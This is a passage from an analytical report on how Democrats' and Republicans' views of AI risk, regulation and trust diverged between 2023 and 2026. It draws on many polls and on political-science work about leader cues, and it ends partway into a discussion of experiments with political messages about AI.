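The largest reversal is on YouGov's question about AI's effects on society. In March 2024, 53% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats expected the effects to be negative (YouGov 2024). In the spring 2026 poll, 41% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats did. The Republican share fell by 12 points and the Democratic share rose by 16, a swing of 28 points. The margin of error on a swing between polls of this size is about 14 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

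The change in the party gap does not show up in the national total. The share of all adults who expected negative effects was 44% in March 2024 and 46% in spring 2026. Reported feelings about AI were also steady. YouGov (2025) found in March 2025 that 54% felt cautious about advances in AI and 47% felt concerned, and both figures were the same a year later.

Fox News polls have repeatedly asked voters how worried they are about AI in general. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 63% of 1,001 registered voters were extremely or very worried in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. Worry rose 13 points among liberals, 11 among independents and 10 among Democrats. Republicans are not among the groups the article lists as having the largest increases, but their change can be roughly estimated. If Democrats and Republicans each made up about 43% of the voters polled,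 and independents 14%, the 7-point overall rise implies a rise of about 3 points among Republicans, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of companies by public reputation, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Washington Times, 2026). The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also grew in the same direction. Anthropic, first included in 2026, had a gap of only 1 point. These scores are weak evidence about fear of AI itself, because opinions of a company depend on much besides its products, including its political conflicts and alliances in Washington. They do show that the party gap in opinions of most of these companies widened over the same two years in which Democrats' and Republicans' general concern about AI diverged.

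The same ranking included a question on how people's own views had changed. In it, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year. That is hard to square with Pew's finding that the share of Republicans who were more excited than concerned went from 11% to 10%. People are often poor judges of how their opinions have changed, which is one reason to prefer repeated questions. (A newly favorable view of AI is also compatible with still being more concerned than excited.)

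### Which side moved

The next table collects the changes in worry. A positive change means that the group became more worried.

| Question | Change among Republicans | Change among Democrats | Gap at start | Gap at end | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, AI ending humanity, 2023–2026* | −1 | +19 | −3 | 17 | 20 |
| YouGov, negative effects on society, 2024–2026 | −12 | +16 | −18 | 10 | 28 |
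| Pew, more concerned than excited, 2023–2026 | −10 | +10 | −13 | 7 | 20 |
| Pew, fewer jobs, 2024–2026 | −2 | +17 | −12 | 7 | 19 |
| Fox News, extremely or very worried, 2023–2025 | about +3 (estimate) | +10 | – | – | about 7 |

*Conservatives and liberals.

Democrats became more worried on every question, by 10 to 19 points. Republicans became more favorable to AI by 10 to 12 points on the two broadest questions, which let people weigh AI's good and bad sides together. Their answers changed little on extinction, jobs and Fox's question about worry. Republicans seem to have become more hopeful about AI but not much less afraid of particular harms from it.

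How much each party contributed to the shift in Pew's data also depends on the starting year. Measured from 2023, Democratic concern rose 10 points and Republican concern fell 10. Measured from 2021, Democratic concern rose 25 points and Republican concern rose 4, so the change looks almost entirely Democratic. Both comparisons are accurate, but Republican concern was at an unusual peak in 2023, so starting there makes what may be partly a return to normal look like new Republican enthusiasm.

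### Changed minds or changed labels

A party's average level of worry about AI can change without anyone changing their opinion. If worried Republicans start calling themselves Democrats, average worry will fall among Republicans and rise among Democrats. The same could happen when people switch between calling themselves liberal and conservative.

YouGov's weighting targets give a sense of how much party switching could matter. YouGov weighted its March 2024 sample to be 33% Democratic and 31% Republican. By spring 2026 the targets were 31% and 33%. If none of the 2 points of adults who left the Democrats had expected negative effects on society, losing them would have raised the Democratic figure from 35% to about 37%. If none of the 2 points who joined the Republicans expected negative effects, the Republican figure would have fallen from 53% to about 50%. Even under these extreme assumptions,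 switching would account for 5 or 6 points of the 28-point swing.

This calculation counts only the net change in each party's size. Worried Republicans and relaxed Democrats could have swapped parties in equal numbers, which would widen the gap without changing the totals. Only a study that interviews the same people more than once could rule that out. Still, few people are likely to change party over AI, which voters rank as a low priority. If switching did widen the gap, it was probably because people who switched for other reasons happened to differ in their views of AI.

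Comparing people by past vote helps check whether the shift came from people changing parties, because a past vote stays the same when loyalties change. In March 2024, 55% of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 expected AI to have negative effects on society, compared with 43% of Biden voters. In spring 2026, the figures were 41% for Trump's 2024 voters and 50% for Harris voters. This is a 21-point swing, smaller than the 28-point swing by party but still large. The check is only partial, because Trump's 2024 voters were not all the same people as his 2020 voters.

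Age would not explain the shift on extinction either. In YouGov's April 2023 retest, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. By spring 2026, the figures were 43% and 44%. These age groups are small, with only 209 people in the older one in 2026, but a 31-point change in the difference between them is far too big to be noise. Young adults lean Democratic and older ones lean Republican, so this change alone should have made Democrats less worried and Republicans more worried. Instead, liberals became more worried relative to conservatives.

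### Polarization or catch-up

Whether the parties have polarized depends on the survey question. On Pew's question they converged, with the gap shrinking from 14 points in 2021 to 1 in 2025 as Democrats, who had been less wary of AI, caught up with Republicans. Democrats have since become the more concerned party by 7 points, half the 2021 gap. Overall, concern has risen 25 points among Democrats since 2021 and a net 4 points among Republicans.

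The gap has widened by only 6 points since 2025. With 1,600 people from each party in each survey, the margin of error on such a change would be nearly 7 points after weighting. The widening is more believable because it continues a trend that began in 2023, but Pew would need at least one more survey to establish that the gap is still growing rather than settling near its present size.

The YouGov society question follows the same pattern. The gap went from 18 points in one direction to 10 points in the other, so it narrowed in absolute terms, but the parties' positions changed more than on any other question.

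Liberals catching up with conservatives can't explain the change on the extinction question, because the two groups were already about equally concerned in 2023. The gap has since grown from nearly nothing to 17 points, which is polarization even though only one side moved. Pew's finding that the change is concentrated among liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans also suggests polarization, because a general alarm about AI, like the one that followed ChatGPT, would probably reach moderates too.

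However, Republicans were the more worried party in a Fox News poll of 1,004 registered voters, conducted from February 28 to March 2, 2026, and covered in *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*. Overall, 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Republicans (58%) and very conservative voters (63%) were among the groups most likely to be concerned.

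The Fox poll is a single reading, so it cannot show whether Republican fear of losing control has grown or faded. But it makes it harder to see liberals' growing worry about extinction as the start of a general split in which the left fears AI and the right does not. It also fits with conservatives' steady answers to YouGov's question. Many conservatives appear to have kept the fear of AI they had in 2023 while becoming more comfortable with its everyday uses.

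The evidence for polarization on extinction therefore depends heavily on YouGov's September 2026 poll, which found a 17-point party gap. A spring poll had found a gap of only 4 points. If the wider gap was largely a response to that summer's news, it could shrink as the news fades, as general concern did in 2024. Another YouGov poll with a double-digit gap between Democrats and Republicans, and not only between liberals and conservatives, would be much stronger evidence that the division is lasting.

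## Party differences over speed, regulation and trust

People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about what to do. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, about 8 in 10 U.S. adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, including most Democrats and most Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times. But about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

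In the question about human control, respondents could rate every aim on the list as important, so they did not have to give anything up. About 8 in 10 also rated protecting workers highly, and most did the same for limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, although a government that pursues one of these aims may have to sacrifice some of another. Saying that AI is moving too fast comes closer to accepting a tradeoff, because slowing it down would also delay its benefits. The parties also divided when Politico asked whether to pause development.

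### Speed

The national figures on speed barely changed in 2026. In January, 6 in 10 registered voters told Fox News that the use of AI was moving too quickly. Pew found 63% in February, YouGov 65% at the start of June and AP-NORC 64% in October.

The party gap was much less stable. In the Economist/YouGov poll of May 29 to June 1, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points (YouGov, 2026). AP-NORC's gap four months later was about 25 points, mainly because its Republican figure was about 16 points lower.

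About 12% of YouGov's respondents didn't choose any of the three speeds, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll did. This cannot explain AP-NORC's lower Republican figure, because pressing undecided Republicans for an answer could only have raised YouGov's 66%. Chance is not a good explanation either, because with about 350 Republicans in each poll, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 points. The two pollsters may have reached different kinds of Republicans, or Republicans may have changed their minds over a summer in which AI executives began calling for a slowdown and Trump opposed one. If either pollster repeated its question, the result would help to explain the difference.

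### China, growth and the environment

AP-NORC also found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give high priority to economic growth and competing with countries like China, while Democrats were more likely to prioritize limiting environmental harm. Slightly less than half of all adults rated competition with China as highly important, well below the share who said the same about human control.

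Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults in which 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Democrats were about twice as likely to call this not too important or not at all important (29% to 14%). The age gap was wider than the party gap, with 26% of adults under 30 and 56% of those 65 and older considering American leadership highly important.

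The parties differ by about as much over AI's effect on the environment. In a June and July 2026 survey, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on environmental protection.

Voters can value the lead over China and still favor caution. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between careful AI development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, 8 in 10 chose careful development. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to favor speed, but Balara reports that majorities in every group preferred caution.

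Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in March 2026 which was the bigger risk, letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might allow a country like China to become the world leader. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43%, strict rules for 33%, and 23% were not sure. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call limited regulation the bigger risk, by 48% to 42%, although a 6-point difference in a poll of this size could be chance. Many Republicans evidently want the United States to lead in AI and also want it regulated. The poll predates the summer's argument over a slowdown, so Republicans' views may have changed by October.

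### How much regulation

Most people in both parties say the government has done too little to regulate AI. Annenberg surveyed people in February–March 2026 and again in June–July, and 93% of the first group answered both times. The share saying "too little" rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. The Republican increase is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that Republican support for regulation was falling before the autumn.

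In the summer survey, only 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans said the government had done too much to regulate AI. But 31% of Republicans said existing regulation was about right, compared with 12% of Democrats.

Some people who expect AI to go well also want more regulation. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), which covers the first survey, 43% of people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country thought the government had done too little, compared with 83% of those who expected a very negative effect.

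However, people who say "the government has done too little" are judging the government's record as well as expressing a view about AI. In 2026 that government was Trump's, so a Democrat and a Republican who wanted the same rules could give different answers because one was more willing to criticize the administration.

### Trust and who holds the White House

The clearest sign of this effect comes from a question Pew asked under two presidents. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the U.S. government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, Democrats had become the more doubtful party, at 74% compared with 61% of Republicans, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

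Most respondents do not see "the U.S. government" as a neutral body. The president appoints the heads of federal agencies and directs much of what they do, so people who trust the president have some reason to trust the regulators too. AI regulation is also new and technical, and most people know little about the agencies involved, so they can judge those agencies by their general opinion of the administration.

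A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Let *g* be the party gap in doubt that would exist whoever was president, and *h* the number of points by which control of the White House shifts it. Then

*g* − *h* = −16 under Biden, and *g* + *h* = 13 under Trump,

so *g* = −1.5 and *h* = 14.5. On these assumptions, Democrats and Republicans would be almost equally doubtful of regulators if the president's party made no difference.

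The calculation assumes that nothing else changed, but Democrats also became warier of AI in those two years. Pew's question about companies helps to separate that change from the effect of who holds the White House. In 2024, 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had little or no confidence in U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026 the figures were 65% and 53%, so the gap between the parties had swung by 13 points. The gap on Pew's question about being more concerned than excited swung by 16 points over the same period. If the question about government would have swung by a similar amount under any president, control of the White House accounts for only the remaining 13 to 16 points of its 29-point swing. In the formula, *h* falls to between 6.5 and 8.

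That may be too low, because Trump's return probably affected opinions of the companies too. The Washington Times (2026) notes that the party gap in views of AI companies grew under an administration that favored deregulation and AI expansion. Democrats who dislike Trump may have come to distrust the companies that seem to benefit from his policies.

Democrats may have lost confidence because of policy as well as party loyalty. The administration reversed earlier federal oversight of AI, and people who want strict rules have good reason to doubt a government that is removing them. Both explanations predict much the same answers from Democrats, so it is unclear from Pew's figures which matters more. Loyalty clearly has limits among Republicans, since 61% of them still doubted the government's ability to regulate AI with their own party in power.

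The change of president also didn't turn Democrats against federal regulation. In the same weeks as Pew's 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on AI. Among Democrats, 57% chose the federal government and 15% the states, compared with 48% and 15% of Republicans. Many Democrats seem to distrust the people now running the federal government but still want it to take the lead.

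Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI more than they trusted the United States. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports a survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, two months after Trump took office. In it, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the EU to do so. Democrats may have preferred the EU partly for its stricter approach to technology, so this result alone doesn't prove that they trusted the United States less because of Trump. Most people in both parties distrusted China.

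National totals can obscure these party shifts. The share of all adults who doubted the government's ability to regulate AI rose only from 62% to 67% between Pew's two surveys, because the parties moved in opposite directions. Fox News found in January 2026 that 63% of voters lacked faith in federal regulation, about the same as in 2023, but the parties could have moved in opposite directions there too. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* also reports a party difference, with most Democrats and independents doubtful and Republicans divided.

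### What this does to measures of concern

If trust in regulators depends partly on who is president, answers to questions that don't mention regulation may too. When Pew asked about AI in daily life, Republicans were more concerned than Democrats in every survey under Biden, but by 2026, under Trump, Democrats were more concerned.

The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on one change of president, and other things changed in those years too. The gap also began to narrow before Biden left office. Another Democratic presidency would provide a stronger test. If the president's party is driving the answers, Democrats' concern should then fall relative to Republicans'.

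Some results in Annenberg's spring survey are consistent with this. Similar shares of Republicans (59%) and Democrats (56%) expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, but more Republicans than Democrats expected a positive effect on government effectiveness (32% vs. 17%) and the economy (27% vs. 13%). People often judge both the government and the economy by who is in power, so the answers on those two topics may partly reflect opinions of Trump.

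People's views of AI can't always be separated from their views of the government, because how dangerous a technology is depends partly on how well someone controls it. A Democrat who became more worried about AI after Trump's election may think the technology itself is more dangerous than she used to, or may think that nobody she trusts is watching it. Either belief could lead her to honestly report more concern, but only the first is a change of mind about AI.

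### Which party people trust on AI

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters from February 27 to March 3, 2026, on which party would handle AI better. According to The Washington Times (2026), 20% chose the Republicans and 19% the Democrats, while 33% thought neither would do well and 24% saw little difference. In the same poll, 46% preferred the Republicans on immigration and 34% the Democrats, and only 19% rated the two as equally good or equally bad.

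In October, AP-NORC found that about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on AI, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said their own party would handle the issue better. A Navigator Research poll found that 23% trusted Democrats more and 25% trusted Republicans more.

Fox News got a very different result by asking people to choose between the parties. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 51% of 1,001 registered voters in April 2026 thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% chose the Republicans, a gap too small to show a real lead. In this format, 84% of Republicans chose their own party and 13% chose the Democrats. NBC's result suggests that many of these choices reflect habit, since most voters do not pick a party when they can decline to.

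Opinions of AI itself follow party lines less closely. In the Fox poll, 53% of Republicans had a favorable view of AI, as did 57% of those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement. 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents had an unfavorable view. Dislike of AI extends well beyond Democrats, since independents were at least as negative.

AI also draws weaker feelings than most political subjects. NBC News (2026) found that 26% of voters felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative, a worse balance than for Trump and slightly better than for the Democratic Party. But 27% were neutral about AI, compared with 6% for both Trump and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Only 5% felt very positive about AI and 22% very negative, compared with 26% and 47% for ICE. When parties have hardened their positions on a subject, more people usually feel strongly about it in both directions and fewer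 are neutral.

### AI compared with immigration and inflation

Annenberg's spring survey of 1,330 adult citizens asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight areas. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better, a gap of 65 points. The gap was wider on the economy, at 75 points, and on immigration and inflation, at 76. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, called the "relative lack of partisan polarization on AI" particularly striking when so much else divides the parties.

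In each party, 22% said Harris and Trump would have done about the same on AI, compared with 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration. Opinions on AI were also less intense. Among Democrats, 47% thought Harris would have been much better on AI, compared with 64% on immigration.

The gap on lowering prescription drug costs was 66 points, almost the same as the 65-point gap on AI, so AI wasn't the only less divisive issue. The AI gap is still much larger than the other gaps in this section. The question asks people to compare two presidential candidates, so their answers mostly reflect how they feel about Trump and Harris. The result is good evidence that AI is less tied to party than immigration is, but it doesn't show much about how far Democrats and Republicans disagree on AI rules.

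### Trust in scientists

Trust in scientists is a useful comparison because scientists don't change with the president. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults, reports that the parties differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, but does not give the size of the difference. The survey ran from October 7 to 16, 2025, though the university publicized the results the following July, so the near-equal levels of perceived risk it found don't reflect opinion after the events of summer 2026.

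The survey also included a broader measure of trust in science, which combined belief in science as a source of knowledge, willingness to let scientists shape public decisions, and confidence that science benefits society. Among people with high scores, 62% supported federal funding for AI research, compared with 32% of those with low scores. The party difference was much smaller, with 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans in support.

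Trust in science had far less to do with fear of AI. In the high-trust group, 48% considered AI mostly or very risky for society, compared with 53% in the low-trust group. Attitudes toward institutions may therefore matter more for what people want done about AI than for how dangerous they think it is. These attitudes also don't always depend on which party holds the White House, since Democrats were more willing than Republicans to support federal spending on AI research even with Trump in charge of it.

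### Where the parties differ most

The table collects the main results. A positive gap means that Democrats were more likely to give the answer.

| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump | Annenberg, spring 2026 | 73% | 8% | 65 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, October 2026 | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
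| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, summer 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI will be bad for environmental protection | Annenberg, summer 2026 | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| U.S. leadership in AI is highly important | Pew, June 2026 | 34% | 54% | −20 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | Pew, 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | Pew, February 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
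| Little or no confidence in companies | Pew, February 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 |
| Support federal funding for AI research | Wisconsin, October 2025 | 54% | 45% | 10 |
| Limited regulation is a bigger risk than strict rules | Napolitan, March 2026 | 42% | 48% | −6 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AI is mostly or very risky for society | Wisconsin, October 2025 | 49% | 47% | 2 |

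The parties differ most on questions that name politicians. The next largest gaps are on pace and priorities, where Republicans put more weight on growth and American leadership and Democrats put more on the environment and rules. These disagreements are familiar and would probably exist under a president of either party. The gap in confidence in regulators is smaller, and it has reversed since 2024, which makes it the clearest case of people judging whichever government is in office.

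Fear of extinction fits that last explanation less well. If worry depended on who was president, conservatives should have become less worried when Trump returned to office, as Republicans did about federal regulation. But on YouGov's extinction question, they were about as concerned in September 2026 as in 2023, under Biden. Distrust of Trump could still have contributed to the large rise in concern among liberals.

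## Whether party leaders shape opinion on AI risk

Liberals became much more worried about AI ending humanity between 2023 and 2026, while conservatives stayed about as worried. One possible cause is leader cues, which are signals from a politician or party about what position supporters should take. Political scientists have studied how these cues work on wars, pensions and climate change, issues that, like AI risk, most voters have little direct experience of.

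### How an issue becomes partisan

The political scientist John Zaller set out the standard account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, a message changes a person's opinion only if the person hears it and then accepts it:

P(change) = P(hear) × P(accept, having heard).

People who follow politics closely hear more messages, but they also know which side each message comes from, so they are better at rejecting those from the other side. Suppose a leading Democrat warns that AI could end humanity, and 80% of attentive people hear the warning but only 20% of inattentive people do. Half the Democrats who hear it accept it. Among Republicans who hear it, 10% of attentive people accept it, compared with 40% of inattentive people, who may not notice the speaker's party. The warning persuades 40% of attentive Democrats and 8% of attentive Republicans, a gap of 32 points.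 Among inattentive people, it persuades 10% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans, a gap of 2 points.

If the leaders of both parties give the same warning, attentive people in both parties shift their opinions in the same direction. Zaller's main example was the Vietnam War. While leaders of both parties backed the war, the Americans who followed politics most closely tended to support it, whatever their political leanings. After leaders divided over the war, attentive liberals and conservatives did too. For an issue to become partisan, leaders have to take visible and opposed positions, the news has to report the disagreement, and supporters have to learn which position their party holds.

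People may share their party's opinions because they followed its leaders or because they chose a party that already agreed with them. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz separated these explanations using repeated interviews with the same people, before and after an issue became prominent. One issue was George W. Bush's 2000 campaign proposal to let workers invest some of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. Lenz found that voters who learned the candidates' positions tended to adopt the view of the candidate they already supported, and he found little sign of voters switching candidates to fit their view of the plan.

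Disagreement between party leaders seems to matter as much as the cues they give. In 2013, James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus published an experiment that varied whether people read that the parties were far apart on an issue. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), which reruns the experiment on language models, reports that the human participants moved toward their own party's stance only when they read that the parties were polarized.

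AI policy began without such a contrast. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found early cooperation between the parties, partly because neither party owned the issue and lawmakers deferred to academics whom both sides trusted. They name four things that can turn a new issue partisan: rival definitions of the problem, the available policy tools, the groups that get involved, and the existing policy area to which politicians attach the issue. AI bills on insurance pricing and on policing, for example, can call up very different party loyalties. The researchers argue that since 2022 AI has become more attached to policy areas that one party already owns, and lobbying has become more coordinated.

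### Climate change as a precedent

In the late 1990s, roughly half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. In a 2011 article in *The Sociological Quarterly*, the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap found that, across ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010, the Republican share fell from about 50% to about 30% while the Democratic share rose from about 60% to about 70%. The gap between the parties grew from about 10 points to about 40.

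Party leaders had taken opposing sides by then. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases, in 1998, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Al Gore, the Democrat whom Bush had defeated for president, then became the best-known campaigner on global warming. McCright and Dunlap also emphasized conservative think tanks, which had spent the 1990s disputing the science. The pattern among individuals fits Zaller's model. Belief in global warming rose with education among Democrats, but the relationship was weaker or even negative among Republicans, as one would expect if educated Republicans knew better which side the message came from.

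Republicans may have grown skeptical of climate change as much in reaction to Democrats as by following their own leaders. In a later study of climate news, Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found more messages from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones, and argued that the Democratic messages drove much of the Republican turn toward skepticism. If they are right, a prominent advocate can reduce support for a cause in the other party. Sanders could reduce Republicans' fear of superintelligence in this way, even though he shares a platform with Bannon.

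Opinion on AI has so far moved differently from opinion on climate. Climate polarization came more from Republicans becoming less worried than from Democrats becoming more worried, whereas liberals account for nearly all of the 20-point swing on YouGov's extinction question since 2023. That swing is also faster, at about 6 points a year compared with a little over 3 for climate, but it depends on a single reading in September 2026.

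### What politicians have said about AI

Trump has taken the clearest position, calling the warnings a hoax and rejecting a slowdown. But on September 29, 2026, he and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord makes his message less clear, because auditors would be unnecessary if the warnings were a hoax. A Republican voter could conclude either that the danger is imaginary or that the companies have it under control.

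The most visible position on the other side is Bernie Sanders's bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. At the September forum where he appeared with Steve Bannon, Sanders blamed both parties, saying that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" whoever controlled it. He also called the president's ignorance of the subject embarrassing. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, told his followers in a video that AI "should not be a partisan issue". According to Common Dreams, he also accused Trump in the video of giving technology investors a free hand on AI in return for their money. A voter who hears both claims is told that everyone should worry about AI and that Trump is to blame for the danger.

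Some Republican leaders disagree with Trump on AI. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has attacked AI as a threat to working people. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposes Trump's attempt to stop states from regulating AI, a policy known as preemption, and tried and failed to pass an AI "bill of rights". The Trump administration told Republican legislators in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters are mostly "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome".

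The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group, has campaigned against preemption. Its survey of almost 6,200 Americans, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), tested quotations from public figures without naming the speakers. Among voters, 44% agreed with Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man". The investor Marc Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation drew 32% agreement and 31% disagreement. Pope Leo XIV's call for AI builders to cultivate moral discernment was the most popular, at 60%. These results show how attractive each message is without the speaker's name attached, but not how many Republicans would have agreed with Hawley if told that Trump did not.

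Democrats and Republicans give similar answers to questions about controlling AI when pollsters leave politicians out. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports an AIPI poll in which 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans wanted Congress to address the loss of control over AI. In the same poll, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted such systems not to be built until people can control them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, polled 750 Republican voters in May 2026. Its *AI Models Republican Voter Survey topline* (2026) records that 85% supported independent security audits of advanced AI companies. On another question, half chose a safety review like the one for new medicines, 41% chose government approval before release, and 9% chose "neither". "Neither" was the only option for people who wanted lighter rules,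 so the question probably overstates how many Republicans want something that strict.

Zaller's conditions are therefore only partly met. Democrats hear a fairly consistent warning, though until late 2025 few of their leaders emphasized the subject. Republicans hear Trump on one side and Bannon, Hawley and several state leaders on the other. In Zaller's model, a divided party sends its supporters mixed messages, which would help explain why conservative worry has barely moved. Levendusky thinks the public is "waiting to see what politicians will do".

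### AI in the 2026 midterms

The November elections gave voters a sharper contrast, but mostly over data centers, the warehouses of servers that run AI systems. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans ran on hard-line stances against data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centers, including an outright ban in Ohio, according to *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by survey researchers for Talking Points Memo.

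Republican voters would have had trouble following their leaders on data centers, since Trump and many of the party's candidates disagreed. Trump strongly supported data centers before the election, and told people who did not want one that they must want to live in "squalor". Texas governor Greg Abbott had said his state would be the center of AI development, but in 2026 he announced a halt to new data center permits. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who told voters the halt was "in name only". Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that a growing number of Republicans made similar switches, including the Senate candidate Ken Paxton, who also lost.

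In the researchers' August survey of 1,000 adults, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. Opponents were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographic traits. The researchers suggest that Republicans lose votes because of their ties to an unpopular industry. Lenz's work suggests that people who already planned to vote Democratic may instead have adopted the opposition they heard from Democratic candidates. The researchers interviewed people only once, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

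AI appears more important to voters in exit polls than in the earlier salience figures. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. But voters could call many issues major, and the economy, fuel prices, corruption and democracy all ranked higher. In the same poll, two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

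The two big AI funding networks did little to tie a position on AI to a party. Leading the Future, which Andreessen and other technology investors back, wants light federal rules and spent at least $54 million. Public First (not the London polling firm of the same name), which Anthropic supports, wants strict rules and spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future has one affiliate for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans, according to HR NEWS. Its best-known success was in a Democratic primary, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million to support him.

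By the autumn, both networks had largely stopped backing candidates directly in general elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributes the industry's change of tactics to a bipartisan backlash. HR NEWS reports that, by his count, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

Individual donors gave a clearer partisan signal. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, and that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. That spending made it easier for Democrats to present AI as the business of Trump's rich allies.

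Little of this was about catastrophe. In the August survey, people who opposed data centers mentioned the environment (28%), quality of life (15%) and utility bills (10%), while 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks data centers represent both voters' fear that AI will replace them and rising energy prices. In the terms that Jacobson and colleagues use, the campaign attached AI to energy and the environment, where the parties already disagreed. Someone who follows a Democratic leader in opposing data centers can do so without becoming more worried about extinction, though a worse opinion of AI in general might increase both opposition and worry. Polls taken after the election could test this, since YouGov and ABC both asked their extinction questions before it.

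### Experiments with political cues

An experiment can isolate a leader's influence by showing a cue, such as the leader's position, to randomly chosen people and comparing their answers with everyone else's. None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described here links a party or leader to a claim about AI catastrophe. The closest ones test political messages about AI and jobs, candidates' positions on AI rules, or party cues on other subjects.

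The largest experiment is in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. It randomly assigned them to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement on AI and automation, or to read nothing. The statements were invented and named no party. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one raised it by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also increased the share who mentioned job losses as a concern by 12.1 points.

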